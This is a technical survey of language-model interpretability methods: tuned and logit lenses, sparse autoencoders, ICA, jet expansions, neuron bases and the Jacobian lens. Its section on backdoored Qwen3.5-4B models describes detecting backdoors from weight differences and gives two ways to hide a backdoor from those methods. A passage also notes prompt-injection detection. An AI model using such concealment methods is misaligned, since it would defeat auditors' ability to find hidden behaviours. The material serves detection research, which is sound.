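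Gurnee and colleagues show this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a two-step question whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate step is "Mars". From lower to higher layers, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. The researchers describe this as a tendency to "skip ahead". They suggest that early signals indicate what kind of token the answer will be, and the lens then ranks the most likely token of that kind first. If so, an early activation that carries only "color" could be enough for the lens to give "red", even if the model hasn't yet found the answer.

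The researchers chose their six example prompts to illustrate such failures, but the tuned lens also recovered fewer known intermediate words than the other two lenses on larger sets of prompts. In roughly the first third of the model, the matrix $A_\ell$ was close to the identity, and removing $b_\ell$ made the tuned lens's readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the tuned lens's advantage at those layers came from general information about which tokens are common, not from the particular activation.

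Matching the output is an advantage for other purposes. Belrose and colleagues detected prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in a model's input) by tracking how the tuned lens's predictions change from layer to layer. The detector was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, though a simpler method that measures how unusual a middle-layer activation is did equally well on those five.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, extended trained lenses to much larger models. Instead of training a full matrix $A_\ell$, which has $d^2$ parameters for vectors with $d$ entries, they trained a low-rank correction to the identity matrix, which has far fewer. This let them fit 482 lenses to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream.

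Their tests on GPT-2 Small also show that different lenses can reach a similar loss. When they trained a full matrix and then cut its correction down to rank 64, the KL divergence at the final layer rose by 54%. When they trained at rank 64 from the start, the divergence was within 7% of the full version's. The lens trained at rank 64 was therefore a different matrix rather than a compressed copy of the full one. The tuned lens's direction for a token is a row of $W_U A_\ell$, so a different matrix generally means different directions for the same words. Pettyjohn and colleagues describe lenses in general as observational decoders, which do not establish a mechanism by themselves.

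### Rebuilding activations from a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has no target outside the activation itself. It rests on the idea that only a few of a model's many features are active at once. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

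where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once. Without it the problem would have no definite answer, because a dictionary with 16 or 64 times as many directions as coordinates can rebuild any activation in infinitely many ways. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest strengths.

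Each feature has two directions. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ reads the feature from an activation, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ writes it back. Studies that compare features usually compare the decoder columns.

The autoencoder's loss does not involve the model's output, so a feature enters the dictionary because it helps reconstruct activations, whether or not later layers use it. Leaving out a rare feature adds little to the average error, even if the feature matters a great deal on the few inputs where it appears. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the consequences on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each data vector had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

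When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

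### Seed, size and data

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders were less consistent across seeds than those trained with the older sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

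Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear when an autoencoder is trained again. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average, because most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

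Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features, compared with 11% of the stable ones. These results are reassuring for anyone who uses an autoencoder's main features, but a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a direction counted as reappearing need not be very close to the original.

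Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ. This can happen when autoencoders are trained on points around a circle, the shape in which some models store the days of the week. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes such autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features. Each feature covers one arc of the circle, and the arcs are smaller when there are more features. If the points are spread evenly, the arcs could begin anywhere, so two runs could find exactly the same plane and share no directions. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space (compared with 80% for the stable ones), so the overlap between their subspaces is much less informative than a shared plane would be.

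The circle also shows why dictionary size matters. Dividing it into finer arcs keeps lowering the reconstruction error, so a larger autoencoder may use its extra features for this instead of for rare concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes from real models and finds that some features in a larger dictionary are new, while others resemble features in a smaller one. A second autoencoder trained on the decoder directions can also break them into simpler, interpretable parts. The paper concludes that the choice of size is subjective and recommends trying several.

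*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reconstruction and similar measures level off with far less data than researchers typically use, but that features become more reproducible with more data. Training that stops when these measures level off may therefore stop too early for the learned directions to be reproducible. The kind of text may also matter. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) hypothesizes that training on text unlike anything the model has learned produces "fake features", which reflect the dataset and not the model, so it proposes training on text that the model generates itself.

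### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

People usually judge an autoencoder's features by whether they can describe them. Dictionaries are too large to check by hand, so a language model usually reads examples of text where a feature is active and writes a description. In a common test, a language model then receives the description and new examples with some tokens marked, and has to identify the examples where the feature was active on the marked tokens. The AUROC on this task is called an auto-interpretability score.

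Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what score a model that had learned nothing would get. They prepared several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version had the weights from before training. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in a third they did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. They trained TopK autoencoders on activations from these versions and the original models.

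For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. They were further apart for the smallest model. In a control, the trained model received new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never had the same vector twice. The control's scores were close to chance.

A random transformer can produce describable features because its activations still carry information about the input. Each token has its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. A feature that is active only on the word "after" is easy to describe, whether or not the model can use the word. The control fits this explanation, since its scores collapsed once tokens no longer had consistent vectors. The number of different tokens that activate each feature also fits. It grew at later layers in the trained models, as expected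 if features become more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models.

The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that the features come from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that this does not rule out autoencoders finding more in trained models. Their measure of token variety separates trained models from random ones, and they cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one.

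Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse test, using a trained language model and making part of the autoencoder random. In different versions, they froze the decoder's directions at random values, froze the encoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They trained the rest of the autoencoder normally on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

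| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores seriously weaken the case for treating benchmark results as proof that the directions are right. But the "partly random" versions differ in how much they could learn. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with one perpendicular to the start, which is a strong alignment in a space with thousands of dimensions. That version could therefore have learned a good deal, so its high scores are weaker evidence about random directions than those of a fully frozen decoder would be.

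### Principal and independent components

The directions in principal component analysis are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, ranked by the variance $w^\top \Sigma w$ along each unit vector $w$. Standard software computes them directly, without a dictionary or a random start.

However, high variance is a poor indicator that a direction is meaningful. Belrose and colleagues found that from layer 4 onward, two coordinates in Pythia 12B varied so much that they dominated the covariance matrix. The first principal components at those layers would mostly describe these two coordinates, whatever the text was about. Principal components must also be perpendicular to each other, and there is no reason to expect a model's concepts to be.

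Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses directions by the shape of the activations' distribution along them, rather than by variance. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Principal component analysis can't rank directions in whitened data because they all have the same variance. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the distributions of the coordinates as unlike a Gaussian, or bell curve, as possible.

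Suppose two independent concepts are each absent 90% of the time, with value 0, and otherwise equal to $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability. Both have variance 1, and so does any equal mixture of them, such as $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$. Excess kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values, and is zero for a Gaussian. It is 7 for each concept but only 3.5 for the mixture. Mixing independent quantities makes them look more Gaussian, so the directions with the highest excess kurtosis are the unmixed ones. If concepts are rare and independent, ICA can therefore find them without labels.

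Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied this to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They describe their approach in the subtitle as interpretation "Without Training Another Dictionary", and it does use much less data. They used one million activations per layer, while Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder. The method avoids gradient training of a large dictionary, but it still learns in the sense of choosing numbers to fit data, because it estimates its directions from activations by optimising an objective step by step.

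Component analysis also requires choices. On GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure with one million activations converged for only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han got 10 layers to converge by scaling every activation to the same length and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged. For the other two layers, they halved the number of components until the procedure worked.

ICA gives separate directions for reading and writing, as an autoencoder does. One matrix turns activations into component scores, and its pseudoinverse turns scores back into activations. Unlike an autoencoder, ICA can't return more directions than the activations have coordinates, so it can't separate all of a model's concepts if they outnumber the coordinates.

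Annotators gave high-confidence labels, such as "after" or "clinical study protocol", to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components. A second annotator tested those labels on new prompts and rejected none. Since all three models were trained, this audit cannot rule out the explanation that Heap and colleagues found for autoencoders. For 54 components, the label mainly concerned a particular word, the kind of feature that a random transformer also produces. Others, such as one in Gemma for referring back to one of two alternatives, would be harder to explain that way.

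Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for autoencoders. In the first, they picked the few features that best separate texts on one subject from the rest and trained a probe on those alone. ICA was competitive with public autoencoders on all three models and consistently better than principal components when results were averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat a type of autoencoder with a smaller dictionary, so having fewer directions to choose among does not fully explain its success.

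The second test removes the features most associated with one subject and checks whether this degrades the probe for that subject more than the probes for other subjects. ICA did better than the public autoencoders when a small or medium number of features were removed. With larger numbers, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better, partly because ICA has far fewer features, so removing the same number takes away a much larger share of them. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings. It also measures the effect on probes, not on what the model writes, so neither result shows that the model uses the directions.

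Directions found by ICA and by autoencoders overlap only partly. Liu and Han compared each component with the closest decoder column in a public autoencoder for the same layer. Among the components they audited, the median cosine was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model, well below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues required for a match between seeds. On a sentence about a visit to a bank, autoencoder features were mostly active on single tokens, while one ICA component stayed active from "bank" through "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Both patterns are easy to interpret and come from the same model, so we can't use interpretability to determine which set of directions the model uses.

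## Directions taken from the weights alone: the logit lens and its relatives

Probes, tuned lenses and sparse autoencoders give directions that depend partly on the text used to train them, whereas directions taken straight from a trained model's weights don't depend on a researcher's choice of text. The most obvious candidates are the rows of the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, because the model uses them to score tokens at its final layer. Using them at an earlier layer assumes that this layer shares the final layer's coordinates, which is often false.

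### The logit lens and its one assumption

The logit lens takes an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ and finishes the computation as though no layers remained:

$$\text{LogitLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

This is the tuned lens's formula without the trained map. At the last layer, the result is the model's real output. At every other layer, the lens measures "Paris" along the row of $W_U$ that the model uses at the end, which assumes that the concept already lies along that direction. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that only the last layers must align with $W_U$. Earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next step of the computation.

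Suppose activations have two coordinates and the output row for "Paris" is $(0, 1)$. At a middle layer, the model stores "Paris" in the first coordinate, so the activation is $(1, 0)$. A later layer copies the first coordinate into the second, which makes the final vector $(1, 1)$. Leaving out normalisation, the model gives "Paris" a score of 1, but the logit lens gives it 0 at the middle layer. The direction that reads the concept correctly there is the output row multiplied by the matrix that describes the later layer:

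$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit lens in effect replaces this matrix with the identity, while the J-lens estimates it.

### Near the output and far from it

The assumption is roughly true late in the network because of the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation again, a token's final score is

$$w^\top h_L = w^\top h_\ell + \sum_{j>\ell} w^\top u_j ,$$

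where $w$ is the token's row of $W_U$ and $u_j$ is what layer $j$ adds. The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the sum, which has fewer terms the closer $\ell$ is to the end.

*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, gives two reasons why training tends to keep the dropped terms small, although residual connections do not guarantee it. First, a layer that adds to its input can leave the input unchanged by adding nothing, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If the size of a change is proportional to the size of the weights, a single change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 incur a total penalty of only 0.1. The post also describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation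 as GPT-2 but rotates its activations at every layer, so the logit lens would give nonsense.

The post describes a typical progression through GPT-2's layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland", later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the last ones refined the guess. For example, after "model with 175", where the real text had "billion", the lens gave "million" at some layers and ended with a comma.

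Another example in the post shows why a missing word is hard to interpret. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" in its first sentence and began the same phrase again in its second. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. Before then, the word could have been present along some other direction, or attention might not yet have copied it from the earlier position, in which case the low rank was correct.

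The lens fails more broadly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often just returns the input token. A possible reason is that some models use the same matrix for input vectors and output scores, so an activation that still contains a token's starting vector tends to give that token a high score. GPT-2 also shares its matrix, but its activations stop resembling the input almost immediately, so sharing the matrix cannot be the whole explanation.

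In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model was describing "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere" while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, in the middle of the network, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In Huginn-0125, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly, the logit lens did produce the right word, though weakly, perhaps because a block that keeps receiving its own output has to read and write in the same coordinates. Both examples were chosen as characteristic of their models, so they don't show how often the logit lens fails.

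### Jet expansions and the neglected remainder

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, developed a way to keep track of what the logit lens leaves out. If every layer were linear, a two-layer network would split exactly into four paths:

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1 .$$

In a two-layer network, one path skips both layers, two pass through one layer each, and one passes through both. A network with $L$ layers would have $2^L$ paths, and a researcher could read each one separately.

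Real layers are nonlinear, so a layer's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each layer with jets. A jet of order $k$ is a Taylor series cut off after the $k$th derivative, which approximates a function near a chosen base point. When the input is a sum, they take a jet at each part and combine the jets with weights that add to one.

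The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, shows how this works. If the input is $3 + (-1) = 2$, the true output is 2. The first-order jet at 3 has value 3 and slope 1, so at 2 it gives the correct output, 2. The jet at $-1$ has value 0 and slope 0, so it gives 0. Putting all the weight on the first jet therefore leaves no error, while equal weights give 1, an error of 1.

Chen and colleagues call the unexplained part the remainder, $\delta$. They compute it by subtracting the paths from the true output, so the equation

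$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{paths}} e(x) + \delta(x)$$

is always exact. The logit lens is the simplest case. Write Dec for the final normalisation followed by $W_U$. A jet of order zero at $h_\ell$ keeps only the value at that point, which gives

$$\text{Dec}(h_L) = \text{Dec}(h_\ell) + \delta .$$

The term $\text{Dec}(h_\ell)$ is the logit lens before softmax, and $\delta$ is the total change the later layers make to the scores. Anyone who has run the model on a prompt can compute $\delta$ for it and check whether it is small.

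A first-order jet adds the derivative of Dec multiplied by $h_L - h_\ell$. Averaged over 100 sentences, its scores were closer to the model's own than the logit lens's were. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens performs poorly, higher-order jets also gave more meaningful tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the closer match may make the interpretations more faithful. But the first-order formula includes the final activation, $h_L$, so if Dec were linear, the formula would reproduce the model's output from any layer, even one that contained no relevant information. A close match therefore shows that the expansion is accurate, but it is weak evidence of what layer $\ell$ had already computed.

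The paper describes its framework as requiring no additional data or training. That is true of the algebra, but in the lens experiments the researchers used gradient descent to choose the jet weights, and they also had to choose the base points and the order. Raising the order does not generally make the remainder vanish, and Chen and colleagues recommend treating the expansions as ways to rewrite a computation rather than as approximations to it.

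In one application that needs no text, the researchers took short paths that depend on only one or two input tokens and evaluated them on the whole vocabulary. This gives a table of which tokens each path promotes after which others. In some tables for OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, the researchers found MLPs that promote particular word endings, such as "-ing". In every case listed, removing the MLPs lowered the scores of the continuations they promoted, by between 0.58 and 14.61.

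The tables also suggested that safety training had left toxic associations in place. The share of toxic word pairs was 0.03445 in Llama-2-7B and 0.03377 in its chat version, although the score on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, fell from 21.25 to zero. The tables alone don't establish this, because a two-word path leaves out most of the context that the chat model might use to suppress a toxic reply. Prompts designed to provoke toxic text provide better evidence. On the hardest of these, the toxicity score fell only from 88% to 84%.

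### Reading weights as words

The logit lens's projection can also turn weights into words. An MLP consists of neurons, and each neuron $i$ has a fixed output vector $v_i$, one column of the MLP's last weight matrix. The neuron's activation $a_i$ depends on the input and sets how much of that vector the MLP adds:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\,v_i .$$

Geva and co-authors (2022) projected these vectors, which they call value vectors, onto the vocabulary. For each vector $v_i$, they ranked the tokens by their scores in $W_U v_i$. Many of the lists centred on a recognisable concept.

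Dar and co-authors extended the idea to other parameters, including whole matrices. In the simplest version, a matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it becomes $W_U W E$, where the columns of $E$ are the tokens' input vectors. The result is a table whose entry for each pair of tokens measures how much reading one token raises the score of the other. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. The method relies on the coordinate assumption twice, since $W$ has to read in the coordinates of the input vectors and write in those of $W_U$.

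Millidge and Black (2022) proposed a more compact summary in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k\,r_k^\top .$$

Each piece takes the input's component along $r_k$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. The method computes these directions from a weight matrix and orders them by strength. Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary gives a ranked list of tokens. Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $r_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the bottom of the list can be as informative as the top.

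Like principal components, the singular vectors $u_k$ have to be perpendicular. The strengths can also mislead, because a large $\sigma_k$ means that the matrix would respond strongly to an activation along $r_k$, but we can't tell from that matrix's weights alone whether the model ever produces one.

### What neurons write

Neuron output vectors have an advantage over singular vectors because the architecture determines which ones to examine. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, whereas the residual stream has no preferred coordinate axes. Researchers had mostly moved away from neurons because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input.

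*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention "John".

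This neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can be negative. When its gate is open, the "John" neuron has only negative activations, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector. Someone who read only the top tokens for that vector would miss "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion. The figure also depends on a judgement about which concepts count as unrelated.

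Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Moving outputs between layers directly tests the assumption about coordinates, and they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

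That result is compatible with the logit lens's failures in the middle of a network, because middle layers can share coordinates with one another without sharing them with the output. In the two-coordinate example, adding $(1, 0)$ has the same effect at any layer before the one that copies the first coordinate into the second. The directions come from the weights alone, but their names depend partly on text because Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the neurons' vectors.

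Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares neurons with trained tools for steering models and detecting harmful text. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons need no training but have to be selected. Shone and Dunlap selected them with a Claude agent or a similarity search, using the passages that activated each neuron most, written descriptions and J-lens readouts.

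People can check individual neurons by hand, but in a large model too many neurons contribute to each prediction for anyone to read them all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

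### A test on backdoored models

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested weight-based directions on versions of Qwen3.5-4B that they had fine-tuned to contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, took the strongest singular vectors of the difference and turned them into ranked lists of tokens. If the backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good readout would put "whale" near the top.

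This method uses no text to find its directions, so it does not need examples in which the backdoor leaves a trace, unlike methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text. When the researchers trained the backdoored models to behave normally on prompts without the trigger, the target word fell far down those methods' rankings, but the best version of the weight-based method was mostly unaffected.

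A direction computed without data cannot pick up a confound from a researcher's labelled examples, but it can still reflect one in the model's training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues also ranked tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned model had learned to respond to them, and for some backdoors the trigger came first or second. It ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The high rank therefore showed that the model had learned to respond to the trigger, but did not show that the trigger activated a backdoor.

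Replacing the logit lens with the J-lens improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all the layers, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of them. The J++-lens is built using labelled tasks as well as text, so the most successful method took its directions from the weights but relied on data to name them.

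The researchers also found two ways to hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods. One is to train only the layers that read from the residual stream, since the singular vectors come from the weights that write to it. The other is to reorder the neurons in each MLP and adjust the surrounding weights to match. The model's outputs stay the same, but the subtraction compares each neuron with an unrelated one.

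## How the Jacobian lens is computed

The J-lens uses a matrix of averaged derivatives to estimate what the remaining layers do to an activation, which the logit lens does not account for. The matrix depends on the texts used to compute the average, so one frozen model can have many different J-lenses.

### From one prompt to an average

Take one prompt and choose a layer $\ell$, a source position $t$ and a target position $t'$ that is the same or later. A small change to the activation at the source also changes the final vector at the target, because attention carries information forward. The Jacobian

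$$J_{t\to t'}=\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

is a table of these effects. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes when coordinate $j$ of the activation changes. If activations have $d$ coordinates, the table has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 such tables for each layer, one for every pair of positions.

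A single Jacobian mixes two things, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*: the model's general tendency to say a word, and the particular use that one context makes of the concept. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over source positions, target positions and their 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\text{mean}\big(J_{t\to t'}\big)\quad\text{over all prompts and all pairs with } t\le t'.$$

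*How to track your tangent space* (2026) also tried using the exact Jacobian at each activation instead of the average. It suggests that details of the context add noise to a single Jacobian and probably make its readouts worse, which would be a reason to average.

The formula does not specify how to weight the pairs of positions. According to the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, the code sums over target positions and then averages over source positions. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba, a different family of models, uses the same estimator and gives every prompt equal weight. If all prompts have 128 tokens and no positions are left out, the result is 64.5 times the plain average over all pairs. That factor hardly matters for the readout, because the model's final normalisation removes it. Averaging over each source's own targets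 first would give a different matrix, because the last position, which has only one target, would count as much as the first, which has 128.

Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of each pair's Jacobian in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total, so the average mostly describes those pairs. Many of them link a position to itself or a close neighbour. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or receive influence from many earlier ones. A variant that keeps only the 10% to 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians found known intermediate concepts more often than the full average did on most of the tasks tested.

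### An example with one ReLU

Suppose activations have two coordinates and, ignoring normalisation, the rest of the network computes

$$(h_1,\,h_2)\;\mapsto\;\big(h_1,\;h_2+2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1)\big).$$

Token A's score is the first output coordinate and token B's score is the second. The Jacobian depends only on the sign of $h_1$:

$$h_1>0:\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_1<0:\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

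If $h_1$ is positive at half the positions in the corpus, the averaged Jacobian has rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If it is positive at 90%, the second row becomes $(1.8,1)$. The table compares the lenses on two activations.

| | A at (2, 0) | B at (2, 0) | A at (−2, 0) | B at (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| J-lens, $h_1$ positive at 50% of positions | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
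| J-lens, $h_1$ positive at 90% of positions | 2 | 3.6 | −2 | −3.6 |
| Model's output | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

On $(2,0)$, the logit lens does not detect B, while the J-lens recovers half of B's score with the first corpus and 90% with the second. The model is the same, but B's direction is $(1,1)$ with the first corpus and $(1.8,1)$ with the second, about 16 degrees apart.

The second corpus makes the J-lens worse for some activations. On $(-2,0)$ the ReLU is off and the logit lens is exactly right, while the J-lens is wrong with both corpora and more so with the second. No single matrix can be right on both sides of a ReLU, so the average derivative is a compromise that gives more weight to common contexts. Under special conditions, Stein's identity implies that a trained regression would find the same compromise.

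### From the matrix to a list of words

To read an activation, the J-lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The J-lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. If $u$ is a token's row of $W_U$, written as a column, the token's J-lens vector is $v=J_\ell^\top u$, and its score before normalisation is the inner product $v^\top h_\ell$.

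In many models, normalisation divides the final vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, called a gain. The gains are the same for every input, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) folds them into $u$ before computing $v$. The division varies between activations, but for any one activation it scales every token's score by the same positive number, so it can change the tokens' probabilities but not their order.

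*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes $v$, with the gains folded in, as the exact direction of steepest first-order increase for the token, averaged over contexts. This is exact for the reading $u^\top h_{\text{final}}$, which leaves out the division, but only approximate for the score the model computes. *REVEAL* (2026) explains that averaging the derivatives of final vectors differs from averaging the derivatives of token scores, because the derivative of the normalisation step depends on the context. For example, when a final vector is twice as long, the same small change to it changes the scores half as much. An average of score derivatives would therefore give less weight to contexts with long final vectors, an adjustment the J-lens does not make.

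The lens also leaves out a constant. Near a known activation $h_0$, the usual first-order approximation to a function $f$ is

$$f(h)\approx f(h_0)+J(h-h_0).$$

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out that the J-lens keeps only the product of the Jacobian and the activation. The readout therefore omits anything the later layers add regardless of the activation. This suits a tool for finding what an activation contributes, but one should not expect the readout to match the model's next-token prediction.

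### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has coordinates, and the J-lens vectors usually span the whole activation space. Any activation is then a combination of J-lens vectors, and there are infinitely many ways to write it as one. Gurnee and colleagues get a more informative definition by allowing only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts. The J-space at a layer is the set of points

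$$\sum_{i\in S} c_i v_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k,$$

where $S$ is a set of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Geometrically, each choice of $k$ vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is all of these cones together. (The formula in the paper's appendix uses linear spans, which would allow negative amounts, but the text around it describes non-negative combinations.)

An activation's J-space component is the closest point of this kind, and the rest of the activation is its non-J-space component. The researchers approximate the closest point with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one vector at a time. At each step, it picks the vector that best matches the part of the activation not yet accounted for, then adjusts the amounts of the chosen vectors.

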